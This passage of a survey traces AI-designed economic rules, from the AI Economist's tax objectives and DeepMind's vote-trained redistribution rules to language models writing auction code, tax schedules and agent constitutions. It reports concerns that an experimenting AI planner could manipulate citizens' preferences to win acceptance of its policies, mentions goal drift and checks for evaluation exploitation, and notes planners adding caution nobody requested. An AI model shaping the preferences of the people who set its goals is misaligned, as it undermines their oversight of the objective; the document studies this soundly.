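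With four workers, the two measures led to similar tax schedules. With ten workers, equality times productivity led to lower overall rates than the other measure and a different pattern of rates on incomes between 9 and 160 coins. Experiments could not determine which schedule was better, because that depends on which measure a society prefers.

### High rates on low incomes

Tacchetti and colleagues, who include one of the AI Economist's designers, point out that the original study recommended marginal rates above 50% at every income and up to 80% on lower incomes. They doubt that voters would accept such rates. The pattern varied between versions. In the 2022 version with four workers, the highest rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest fell on the brackets on either side.

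The poor can gain overall even when low incomes are taxed at a high marginal rate. If the rate is 80% on the first 60 coins and 50% above that, workers who earn 10, 30, 60 and 300 coins pay 8, 24, 48 and 168. The revenue is then divided equally, giving each worker 62 coins, so the poorest ends up with 64 coins instead of 10. But she keeps only a fifth of any extra coin she earns, while the richest keeps half. Voters might well object to that even if they approved of the final distribution.

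If the intended objective includes a tax that voters would accept, the written objective is incomplete. A designer could limit rates or require them to rise with income, though this would probably lower the score. Zheng and colleagues found that simpler schedules tended to produce less welfare, and they could not explain the learned ones intuitively. In the divided worlds, rates depended on which workers lived near the materials. The researchers see these peculiarities as evidence that the planner adapts to its circumstances. That is plausible, but without an explanation of the rates, a government could not easily tell a useful adaptation from a quirk of training.

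### Who chooses the objective

Zheng and colleagues list as an advantage that the designer is "free to choose any policy objective", including one that cannot be handled with algebra. This leaves open who the designer should be and whose values the objective should express.

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, uses the AI Economist as an example of a technology that might one day make policy. His argument is that politics should first establish a society's fundamental values, that governments should then adopt the policies that serve those values best, and that AI may become better than people at finding such policies. He considers five objections:

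- People may need to take part in politics in order to flourish.
- Government may lose its legitimacy if people do not take part in it.
- Machines are not moral beings and perhaps should not make decisions about people's lives.
- Citizens could not follow the machine's reasoning.
- It would be unclear who was accountable for its decisions.

Sætra concludes that none of these is decisive, as long as people keep control of society's direction and basic goals and the system has controls and a backup.

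That condition is hard to meet. Sætra acknowledges that technical questions are also political, and the AI Economist provides many examples. A parliament could vote to balance equality and productivity but leave the formula to engineers. The engineers would then decide that the richest person's money has no value, that year ten matters less than year one, and that rates may fall as income rises. To control the goal, the parliament would have to understand and approve those decisions too. The decisions would matter just as much if the planner were a language model, and regardless of whether a trained planner counts as an agent with its own goal.

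Mökander and Schroeder are more critical in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024). They imagine a state that agrees to reduce inequality and lets a reinforcement learning system experiment on its actual population by continuously adjusting taxes. Officials choose the goal, which taxes the system may change and what data it may use. Mökander and Schroeder assume that the system works as intended, so better engineering would not answer their objections. These objections come from the sociologist Max Weber's account of rationalization, in which calculation of the most efficient means gradually replaces custom and personal judgement.

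One objection is that a system built to maximize equality gives no weight to competing values, such as individual freedom, unless someone includes them. Zheng and colleagues' method lets a designer add those values to the formula, but the designer must then decide how much weight to give freedom relative to equality. Democracies often leave such questions open and settle them case by case. Mökander and Schroeder also object that the system treats taxpayers as sources of revenue and subjects of experiments, while citizens may see tax as something they owe one another.

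They do see a democratic benefit: a computer needs an explicit goal, which the public can debate even without understanding the tax code. The AI Economist partly supports this, since anyone can read its two formulas and work out what they reward. But a public debate would probably use the names "utilitarian" and "equality times productivity", which hide much of what the formulas do.

Zheng and colleagues hope that publishing their code will help "democratize" policymaking by letting more people inspect and debate it. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra has since warned against careless talk of the "democratization" of AI. Open code lets people find a questionable weight in an objective but does not give them the power to change that weight.

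In 2020 the researchers declined to endorse the learned tax schedule for the real economy, and in 2022 they wrote that the results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". They also warned that someone could use a future version to increase inequality and hide the decision behind an AI system's results.

Mökander and Schroeder's most serious worry is that a system that experiments on real people would learn how taxes change their attitudes, and could use this to make them more willing to accept its policies. It would then be influencing the preferences that are supposed to determine its goal. Even if voters approved the objective at every election, it would become less clear that the objective was theirs. The AI Economist could not have tested this because its simulated workers have fixed utility functions, so taxes can change only their behavior.

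## Redistribution rules trained on people's votes, 2022 to 2025

The designers of the AI Economist wrote its welfare functions themselves. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, mostly at Google's AI company DeepMind, tried to take the objective from the participants instead. They trained a neural network to share out money in a small investment game and scored it by how many players were expected to prefer its way of sharing to a rival's. They argue that this relieves researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, of the burden of choosing the objective.

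### The investment game

The game has four players and lasts ten rounds. Each player receives an endowment of coins every round. One always gets 10, and the other three all get the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a "referee" then pays all of it out to the players.

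The researchers took three payout rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule gives each player a quarter of the fund. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in. The liberal egalitarian rule bases each player's share of the fund on the fraction of her endowment that she contributed, so a poor player who gives everything receives as much as a rich player who does the same.

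Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, and the players contribute 5, 4, 2 and 0. The 11 coins grow to 17.6. Each cell gives a player's payout, followed in brackets by her total for the round, including the coins she kept:

| | Gave 5 of 10 | Gave 4 of 4 | Gave 2 of 4 | Gave 0 of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 (9.4) | 4.4 (4.4) | 4.4 (6.4) | 4.4 (8.4) |
| Libertarian | 8.0 (13.0) | 6.4 (6.4) | 3.2 (5.2) | 0 (4.0) |
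| Liberal egalitarian | 4.4 (9.4) | 8.8 (8.8) | 4.4 (6.4) | 0 (4.0) |

Under the egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin she contributes, so she earns most by giving nothing. The libertarian rule makes contributing worthwhile for everyone but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule discourages the richer player from contributing, because if all four players contribute everything, the fund is 35.2 coins and each gets 8.8, less than the 10 she could have kept. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under the egalitarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute, while the richer player's contributions stayed flat.

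### Simulated players and simulated votes

Training a network by reinforcement learning takes millions of games, far more than people could play. Koster and colleagues therefore recorded about 4,000 people playing under various rules and trained a second network to imitate them. This second network uses everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts so far to predict how many coins a player will contribute next, so four copies of it can play a whole game without people.

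The payout rule is also a network that takes in the four players' endowments and contributions each round and returns four shares that add up to 1. During training, simulated players went through ten rounds under this network and ten under a rival rule, and a formula then gave each player's probability of voting for the network. Training adjusted the network 10,000 times to raise its expected number of votes, using 2,048 simulated votes each time.

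The researchers chose the rival by holding a tournament among simple rules. These rules differed in how much a player's payout depended on her own contribution and in whether contributions were measured in coins or as a fraction of endowment. The liberal egalitarian rule won the most simulated votes against every opponent, so they trained the network against it.

### Elections among new players

New groups then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, without knowing which was which. They then voted for the one they wanted for a final, paid game. Each of the four votes added 25 percentage points to the chance of getting the rule it was cast for, so no player could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

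| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated "rational" players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 219 | 62.4% |

The learned rule is broadly liberal egalitarian, with a penalty for free riders. It pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

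The "rational" players in the fourth test were simulated and adjusted their contributions to raise their own earnings. The rule trained on them paid mainly the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. The rule failed with real people because the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. The two learned rules were about equally popular when all four players had the same endowment and when the endowments were 10, 4, 4 and 4.

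For the last test, the researchers trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour, using the same simulated voters, and paid them £2 for each real vote they won. These referees responded less to contributions than the network did, and they rewarded poorer players too little for their generosity. Koster and colleagues consider them a strong comparison because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. But each referee had only a few practice games, and the test covered a single set of endowments (10, 4, 4, 4), so it does not rule out that people could have found an equally popular rule.

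The learned rule did worst against the liberal egalitarian rule when endowments were very unequal, winning 47.4% of the votes in the two most unequal conditions combined. Koster and colleagues report no reliable difference there, but their one-tailed test could only detect a preference for the learned rule. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), the preprint of the study, lists the conditions separately and shows that the learned rule won only 43.5% of the votes when endowments were 10, 2, 2 and 2.

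### A formula in place of votes

The stated objective was a rule that people prefer by majority, but no real votes entered the network's score. The written objective was the sum, over simulated players, of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 (R_A − R_B))),

where p is the probability that a player votes for rule A over rule B, and R is her total payout from the fund over ten rounds divided by her endowment. The researchers chose this formula because relative payouts had best predicted votes in their pilot studies. They report that changing the 1.4 made little difference to the resulting rule.

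Dividing by the endowment gives poorer players more weight. A player with an endowment of 4 votes for rule A with probability 80% if it pays her four coins more in total than rule B. The same difference raises the richer player's probability to only 64%. When the two rules are nearly tied, a coin paid to someone with an endowment of 2 adds five times as many expected votes as a coin paid to the richer player. This resembles the AI Economist's inverse-income weights, but the weights here come from a pattern in people's votes instead of a judgement about what is fair.

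The formula also leaves out the coins that players keep. Suppose the richer player contributes all 10 coins in every round under one rule and gets 8.8 back, while under another she contributes nothing and gets nothing from the fund. The formula makes her almost certain to vote for the first rule, although that rule leaves her 12 coins poorer after ten rounds.

Real votes did not follow the formula closely. In the preprint's analysis of the contests with the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, the raw number of coins a player received also predicted her vote, as did factors the researchers had not measured. The learned rule narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian one among simulated players at every level of inequality, with 51.0% to 51.9% of the vote. Among real voters, its share ranged from 43.5% under the greatest inequality to 64.5% under equality.

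A rule can also win most of the votes without winning a majority in most groups. For example, a rule that wins all four votes in half the groups and one of the four votes in the rest has 62.5% of the votes but a majority in only half the groups. Koster and colleagues counted votes across all groups in both training and testing.

Much of the objective therefore still came from the researchers. They recruited paid online workers in Britain and the United States, gave every vote equal weight, and decided that each unequal group would have one rich player and three poor ones. They also chose which rival rules to put to a vote, and a vote between two rules does not show how people would judge a third. The preprint reasonably presents this choice of rivals as one way people keep control of the process, though the researchers have that control, not the voters.

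Even so, the method has an advantage over a welfare function that researchers assume. New people can vote on the finished rule, and their votes can reveal errors in the formula, as they did when inequality was greatest.

### Majorities, explanations and "AI government"

A rule trained to win votes may sacrifice a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think it is less serious in their game, because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as they do in most societies. They wrote in a summary for DeepMind's website that they had arranged for the minority to be the better-off player. For other uses, they suggest adding protections to the score, much as laws protect minorities. But somebody would have to write those protections, so researchers would again decide part of the objective.

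The richer player in this game was also protected because the others needed her money, so a rule that gave her too little back reduced everyone's income. Many minorities lack that protection. Training a network only to win votes would do little to protect people whose contributions nobody needs.

To make the payout network easier to interpret, the researchers gave it no memory of earlier rounds. Its behaviour can therefore be plotted as a single surface showing how the division of the fund depends on what the rich and poor players contribute. The network also treats the four seats identically and cannot track an individual's history, which helps privacy. Players rated the learned rule as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian one. Koster and colleagues call this incongruous, since an equal split is about as simple as a rule can be. The ratings may reflect how much people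 liked a rule more than how well they understood it.

Koster and colleagues also deny that their results support "AI government". They describe Democratic AI as a research method for proposing policies, with elected representatives deciding whether to adopt them.

The name "Democratic AI" drew criticism. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, 2022) describes the work as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argues that democracy also requires political leadership, organized groups and deliberation. Deliberation matters most for the objective, because people may change their minds when they hear each other's reasons, and a system that adds up existing preferences gives them no chance to do so. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of Democratic AI's designers, later accepted that training on votes gives only a limited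 version of democracy. They hope that language models will help people deliberate as well as vote.

### Elections without a chosen rival

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, removed two of the researchers' choices, the rival rule and the voting formula. Their method starts with a random payout rule and repeats four steps:

1. Groups of four people play two games under the same rule and vote for the game they preferred.
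2. One network learns to imitate their contributions, and a simple statistical model learns to predict their votes from everything that happened in each game.
3. The payout network trains against a copy of itself for the votes of these simulated players.
4. The improved rule goes to new groups of people, unless the latest training has brought no meaningful gain.

Votes between two games played under the same rule are informative because people play differently each time. If players who earned more from the fund in one game tend to vote for that game, the vote model learns this, and the payout network can then be trained to produce such outcomes. The researchers do not need to assume that people vote based on relative payouts, or even on their own payouts.

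The process stopped after seven cycles, having involved 1,656 participants and cost about $40,000. The finished rule resembled the one from Democratic AI, including in not paying low contributors, but developing it took about a quarter as many human games. The two methods used different rivals and vote models but produced similar rules, which suggests that the rule's general shape does not depend on the original formula. The evidence that people prefer the rule is weaker. It won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p < 0.06).

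Researchers must still choose the game and the sample, and decide to give each person one vote. Balaguer and colleagues add that the method is suitable only where people can safely live under unfinished rules, starting with a random one. A country could not try out its tax system this way. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants may try to sway the final rule if they know their behaviour will shape it. For example, a rich player could hold back her contributions until the network learned to offer her better terms.

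### A return to welfare

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues went back to an objective chosen by researchers. In their game, a manager gives four players resources from a common pool that holds at most 200 units. Each player keeps some of what she receives and returns the rest, and the returned amount grows by 40%. The pool stays level if players return about 71% of what they receive, but each player earns more in the short run by keeping everything.

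The manager's written objective was the total amount that all players kept over the whole game, and it did not include equality. Koster and colleagues present the change as an improvement because the new system maximizes the group's long-term welfare instead of its votes.

When people played under a manager that always shared equally, the pool usually ran out. A manager that gave to each player in proportion to their last return kept some games going but permanently excluded anyone who once returned nothing. The learned manager produced a total about 150% higher than the proportional one, with less inequality. It typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then drew them back with a generous offer, and it shared more equally when the pool was full.

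The researchers then wrote a simple rule to imitate it, a mixture of equal and proportional sharing in which the weight on equal sharing is

w = (R/200)²²,

where R is the size of the pool. With 180 units in the pool, w is only 0.10, so sharing is almost entirely proportional. With a full pool it is 1, and everyone gets the same.

Players earned more in total under a retrained version of the learned manager than under this simple rule, but their earnings were less equal. They still preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. The learned manager was the better choice for maximizing total earnings, but the simple rule was probably better if the objective was a rule that people would choose for themselves.

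The ratings are weaker evidence than an election would have been, because each group rated only the manager it had just played with. The comparison also favoured the simple rule, because players were told how that rule worked but were told only the aim of the learned manager. But being easy to explain is a real advantage of a simple rule, and total earnings do not measure it.

### The circularity problem

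All the systems trained on imitated players face what Tacchetti and colleagues call a paradox. Designers need a good model of people to train a mechanism, but people behave differently under different mechanisms, so they need the finished mechanism to collect the right data for the model. Simulated players trained to copy people's behaviour under old rules may behave unrealistically under new ones.

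Balaguer and colleagues saw signs of this in HCMD-zero. They tested successive models of the players on contributions from the fourth cycle. The second-cycle model's prediction error was 23.3% higher than the fourth-cycle model's, and the third-cycle model's was 13.8% higher. Part of the gap arose because the fourth-cycle model was larger and had trained on the data used in the test. But the older models also did progressively worse as the rule changed, as one would expect if people were adapting to it.

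HCMD-zero deals with the problem by changing the rule a little at a time and collecting new data after each change. Democratic AI and the common-pool study also fed data from earlier learned rules back into their models. This helps the model fit the rules being learned, but it does not guarantee that the process ends at the rule people would like best, since people vote only on rules that the process has reached. In the common-pool game, though, the simulated players accurately predicted how people would do under the simple rule, although none of their training data came from it.

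Another solution is to train the rule without human data. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a payout rule on simulated players who learn by trial and error, restarting them with new strategies each time the rule changed. The researchers chose the players' average earnings as the objective. In a test with 236 groups of people, the rule produced higher earnings than four simpler rules, though the researchers had to discard 39% of responses because participants had dropped out. None of those four rules was trained on models that imitate people. In Democratic AI's direct comparison, the rule trained on rational players produced less in total and lost the vote.

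*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) also replaced people with simulated players, who switch between cooperating and defecting according to a fixed formula. The learned planner achieved almost full cooperation. Using a fixed formula avoids the circularity because the planner's actions don't change the formula, but real people may not follow it.

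Researchers now also use language models to simulate voters, which could supply opinions on rules that no one has yet tried. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reproduced party vote shares in the 2021 Czech election with little error, but its method does not predict how individuals vote. *General Decision Models* (2026) simulated about 330,000 voters in the 2024 US presidential election. When the model had only demographic information, in every state it got wrong it predicted a win for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump won. A mechanism trained to win the votes of such simulated voters could inherit their partisan lean. Researchers could detect this lean by comparing the simulation with the real result, but a new redistribution rule has no real result until people have lived under it and voted.

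## Language models that write the rules, 2024 to 2026

Language models can act as the designer as well as the voter. The design systems described so far worked from a formula or a score. A language model can also take its objective from written instructions in ordinary words, called a prompt, and it can produce rules as computer code, tax rates or sentences. Most experiments since 2024 have still used a numerical score to select rules, but a few gave the model only a written objective.

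### Auction rules as code

In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Guo and Conitzer had language models write rules as short Python functions. An economist can read a five-line function and see what it rewards, which she cannot do with a linear program's table or RegretNet's weights.

For each problem, the researchers wrote three pieces of code by hand:

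- A template with one function left blank. In an auction for one item, the blank function decides who wins and the template works out the payment.
- A repair step, which turns any function the model might write into rules that meet the requirements, such as truthfulness.
- A simulator, which draws thousands of random bidders and calculates the score, such as average revenue.

FunSearch, an existing program for evolving code, ran the search. In each round, it put one or more of the best functions so far into the prompt, and the model wrote a new one. The repair step then corrected the new function, and the simulator scored it.

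The repair step relies on a result of Myerson's. In an auction for one item, a bidder has no reason to lie if raising her bid can never make her lose, and if a winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. A model can easily write a function that breaks the first condition. Suppose that, given the other bids, a function awards a bidder the item if she bids between 0.3 and 0.5 or above 0.7. If she values it at 0.6, she should bid 0.4, because an honest bid would lose. The repair code tries bids from 1 downward until she stops winning, at 0.7, and makes that her price. She now gets the item for 0.7 if she bids more than that, and nobody gets it if she bids 0.4.

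Like GemNet's price changes, this repair makes the rules truthful whatever the model produces. It can reduce revenue, because a higher price leaves the item unsold more often. The simulator scores the rules after repair, so functions that need a lot of repair tend to drop out.

### Rediscovering the virtual value

In the first test, two bidders drew their values independently from a distribution in which low values were more common than high ones. The model had to write a function that turned a bid into a number, and the template sold to the bidder with the higher number unless both were negative. The function that earns the most was already known to be Myerson's virtual value, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

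GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model, started from a function that always returned 0. It generated v, then v − F(v) × f(v), then v − F(v)/f(v), with many others in between, and reached Myerson's virtual value formula after about 200 rounds. Later alternatives scored lower, so the search settled on that formula.

Liu and colleagues included most of Myerson's solution in the prompt. They told the model to score each bidder from her own bid alone and to treat negative scores as a refusal to sell. They also supplied F and f as functions and limited the code to five lines. The search therefore only had to find the right expression in v, F and f.

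Stronger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote the formula in the first or second round. When the researchers asked for an explanation, the models cited Myerson's theory. The researchers concluded that these models had connected the task with prior knowledge of his auction, and noted that this would help little with an unsolved problem.

GPT-4o made the connection only when the prompt began with the sentence "You are a mechanism design expert." When the researchers deleted that sentence and kept the task, the repair step and the simulator the same, GPT-4o no longer produced the formula immediately and searched step by step, much as GPT-3.5-Turbo had. The deleted sentence did not mention the goal, so the score would still have favoured the same formula in a long enough search. In a short search, though, such a sentence could determine which rules the seller ends up with.

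### Rebates and a readable RegretNet

Liu and colleagues also had a model design VCG rebates, a problem Guo and Conitzer had earlier tackled with linear programs. Four people each wanted one of two identical items, and their values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each winner paid the third-highest bid, so the two winners together paid 0.8 on average before rebates. The model had to fill in the function that set each person's rebate from the other three bids.

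If the rebates totaled more than the group had paid, the repair code cut them as evenly as it could. To keep each person's rebate independent of her own bid, it subtracted the largest cut that any bid of hers could have caused.

| Rebate rule | Average amount returned | Share of the average payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known formula: half the lowest of the other three bids | 0.494 | 62% |
| Evolved code | 0.584 | 73% |
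| Evolved code that imitates a trained network | 0.592 | 74% |
| The network itself, based on RegretNet | 0.625 | 78% |

In an auction for one item between two bidders with correlated values, the evolved code and an adapted version of Myerson's auction both earned 0.3857, while RegretNet earned 0.3878. RegretNet's lead is small enough that a slight breach of truthfulness might explain it.

The researchers first trained a network on the original objective, then scored the language model's code by how closely its output matched the network's. People cannot read the network's rules directly, but they can read the code, which approximates them. The network returned 0.625 and the code 0.592, so the two sometimes pay different rebates, and a regulator who read only the code would not know when.

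The models' code also often used functions that are common in AI programming, such as the sigmoid and convolution, although these have no special relevance to auctions. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model trained less on such code might do better. Only functions that a model proposes can be scored and selected, so the model's training can affect the rules even when the objective is an exact formula.

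### Tax planners that learn from the prompt

In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) had language models set policy directly instead of writing code. Each prompt contained a description of the setting, the policies tried so far with their results, and a request for the next policy. The model's weights never changed, so it could learn about the simulation only from the prompt.

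The researchers tested this in three games and scored the planner by the players' total reward. In Harvest, seven players pick apples that grow back only if enough remain nearby, and the planner taxes players according to how many they have recently picked. In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, and the planner sets rewards for harvesting, cleaning and everything else. In Escape Room, two of five players must accept a small penalty to open a door for the others, and the planner can reward them for it.

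The table gives each method's final score, followed in brackets by the number of simulated steps it needed to settle on a policy. The count excludes the steps players spent adapting to each policy.

| Planner | Harvest | Clean Up | Escape Room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 (36,000) | 35.6 (90,000) | 25.3 (32) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 (51,000) | 39.2 (89,000) | 24.4 (34) |
| The AI Economist's method | 44.7 (984,000) | 43.9 (2,465,000) | 23.5 (5,050) |
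| Best option so far, with occasional random trials | 44.0 (587,000) | 38.2 (2,003,000) | 24.0 (4,840) |

The language models needed between 19 and 158 times fewer steps than the AI Economist's method and reached similar final scores except in Clean Up. They did significantly worse when the researchers removed the description of the setting and asked them only to maximize an unspecified function. The description evidently let them use what they had learned in training about such situations.

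Training may also have made the language models cautious. The AI Economist's method settled on a reward of about 2.75 for cleaning the river, while Gemini settled on about 2.0 and scored lower. Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the models tended to avoid extreme values, especially when the rewarded action, such as cleaning, did not itself produce apples. The models also tended to make small changes to earlier policies rather than try very different ones. A government might welcome this caution, but the researchers had not asked for it, and it lowered the score they had told the models to raise.

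The same researchers found that the AI Economist's planner did just as well when they replaced everything it observed about the economy with a row of ones. A fixed set of tax rates was therefore good enough in that simulation.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for both the government and the taxpayers. Each of the 100 taxpayers had a written biography and a skill level drawn from US census data. Once per simulated tax year, the government could move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points. The researchers fixed the objective as the sum, over all taxpayers, of utility divided by pre-tax income.

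The planner's schedule produced 93% more welfare than the US federal schedule, while rates based on Saez's approach produced 114% more. Saez's formula also did better than the planner in a simpler economy with three tax brackets, although the abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez's solutions. The Saez rates had an advantage because the researchers found them by searching around the language model's schedule.

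The planner's performance also depended on single sentences in its prompt. One sentence encouraged it to try new rates, and another encouraged it to keep the best rates it had found, but neither changed the objective. The planner reached 84.9% of the best possible welfare with both sentences, 77.9% without the first, and 63.0% without the second.

The researchers wrote the welfare formula, but some of its inputs were language models' judgements about what people would tolerate. In the version with seven brackets, a model used each worker's biography to classify her as satisfied or dissatisfied with her taxes, and a dissatisfied worker lost a fixed amount of utility. In one example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 counted as satisfied partly because he kept 68 cents of his next dollar, above a target of 65. Language models also set the size of the loss, so that one badly set rate would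 halve a worker's utility.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner each year from candidates who published platforms. In a group of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

### "Best for society"

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the planner and gave it no formula. The simulation ran for 120 months with 50 households, also played by a language model. The planner's prompt listed every household's income and wealth, the recent tax rates, and recent figures for productivity and equality. It then instructed the planner: "Adjust the tax rates to build a society that you consider best for society."

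The researchers judged the results by multiplying equality by productivity. On this measure, TaxAgent roughly matched Saez's formula and the US federal schedule for the first 40 months and beat both after that, mainly by keeping equality high. The result was similar when the researchers changed the underlying model, though TaxAgent's lead slipped after month 100 with GPT-4o.

Nobody had told the planner to maximize that product. The two figures in the prompt were a strong hint, but "best for society" could also mean lower taxes, less poverty or more leisure. The high score shows that the planner's policy did well on the researchers' measure, but not that the planner interpreted the instruction as they did, or as the public would have. The researchers had also told the planner to return only seven numbers without showing its reasoning, so they had no explanation to check.

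Wang and colleagues see the lack of a formula as an advantage. They argue that a language model can go beyond rigid assumptions about welfare and reflect diverse views as a "superposition of social consciousness". A model trained on many people's writing contains many views of a good society, but some people write far more than others, and the researchers did not compare the planner's choices with what any group of people wanted.

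The planner also accepted less equality when productivity fell sharply and restored it when production was stable. Wang and colleagues call this flexibility, which it may have been. Because the planner had no stated weights for equality and productivity, an observer could not tell whether it was applying the same objective to new conditions or whether its objective had changed, as can happen in experiments on goal drift.

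A more specific goal leaves less room for interpretation, though it can still leave things out. In *Economic World Model* (November 2026), a language-model planner could test policies in a model of the economy before choosing one. When its goal was social welfare, it chose higher and more progressive income taxes, which raised welfare by 34.4% and reduced GDP by 11.1%. When its goal was a larger pension fund, it raised the average contribution rate from 9.4% to 17.5%. The fund grew by 87.1% and GDP fell by 2.5%. The planner pursued the stated goal in both cases, but a finance minister who asked for more welfare might have assumed that GDP would not fall so much.

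### Rules of conduct for AI agents

Language models can also write rules for other language models to follow. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two teams, with six AI agents in total, gather materials for building projects. Every ten turns the game eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so only two can survive all 40 turns. Agents can share, send messages, steal or attack. They receive a set of written rules for how to behave, which the researchers call a constitution.

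The researchers scored each constitution by

S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict,

with a minimum of 0. Productivity is the completed share of the projects, survival is the share of agents still alive at the end, and conflict is the frequency of aggressive acts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, proposed changes to the rules over 30 rounds and also played the agents.

| Constitution | Score | Productivity | Share of actions spent on communication and other social acts |
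| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage opponents, hoard resources, protect yourself | 0 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Five rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Seven evolved rules | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved rules are ranked by priority. The first is to deposit needed materials immediately, and others include moving towards whatever the team lacks most and avoiding conflict unless attacked. Agents told to be helpful and honest spent most of their turns sending messages, and their results varied more from run to run. Both the designer and the agents have to interpret a rule written in words, and "deposit immediately" leaves the agents less to interpret than "be helpful".

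The evolved rules came close to the highest possible score of 0.6. But survival, one of the researchers' three aims, had almost no influence on the search. They included it out of concern for the worst-off, yet the game always eliminates four agents, so every constitution that kept the agents from killing each other received the same 0.1 points for survival. The evolved rules' entire advantage over the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules came from higher productivity.

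The comparison with Claude also shows the value of feedback more clearly than it shows that a language model cannot write good rules in one attempt. Kumar and colleagues describe Claude as having explicit knowledge of the objective. The prompt they published explains the game in detail, but it does not mention the score or its weights, and it states that there is no explicit winner. Claude therefore had to infer what the rules were for, and the rules it wrote included staying alive and outcompeting the other team. The evolutionary search had 30 rounds of scores to guide it.

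Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, gave a language model limited power over the rules of simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. This designer, Google's Gemma 3 12B, could add statements to the players' prompts and change how many rounds of discussion they had. It could not change the payoffs, so its statements worked only if the players, who were also language models, acted on them. The designer could also read each player's private information, which removes the main difficulty of ordinary mechanism design. Huh and Mohapatra told it to be conservative and suggest changes only when needed, but left it to judge when that was.

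### Two goals and one researcher model

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) tested most directly how a designer's work changes with its goal. Claude Opus 4.6 acted as a researcher and supervised a second language model, which wrote a program to control all the players in a game. The researcher model could rewrite the second model's prompt, the feedback it received, the helper functions it could use and the number of attempts it had. It could not change the game, the final evaluation or the second model's weights. It kept a change only if the score improved, which happened with 47 of its 93 proposals.

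One of the games was a ten-player version of Clean Up. In half of its eight runs the goal was efficiency, the players' total return per step. In the other half it was maximin, the return of the worst-off player. The table gives averages over two runs for each combination of goal and second model, along with the hand-made setup from which the researcher model started:

| Second model | Goal | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off player's return |
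| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hand-made setup | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Maximin | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hand-made setup | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maximin | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When the goal was efficiency, the instructions the researcher model wrote led to some players cleaning all the time while others ate. It added an explicit fairness mechanism in all four runs where the goal was maximin, and in none where the goal was efficiency. In three of the maximin runs cleaning duty rotated, and in the fourth all the players switched together between cleaning and harvesting. The standing instructions given to the researcher model were the same for both goals and did not mention rotation.

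With Gemini, near-perfect equality would have reduced efficiency by only 1%. The efficiency runs still left the worst-off player with less than the hand-made setup did. As in Conitzer's divorce example, the objective did not include fairness.

Changing only the prompt worked less well. Gallego gave an existing prompt-optimization method a similar number of trials. One maximin run with Claude Sonnet ended with every player cleaning and nobody eating, so all of them did equally badly.

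Gallego describes a "delegation boundary" in which a person decides what to optimize and the model decides how. The boundary held in these runs. Gallego inspected the final setups from all 12 runs, four of them in another game, and found no attempt to exploit the evaluation. But the researcher model also wrote its own goals for the second model, such as a "fairness alert" that appeared whenever the worst-off player's return fell below zero. The second model worked towards these intermediate goals, which were linked to the person's chosen objective only through the final score.

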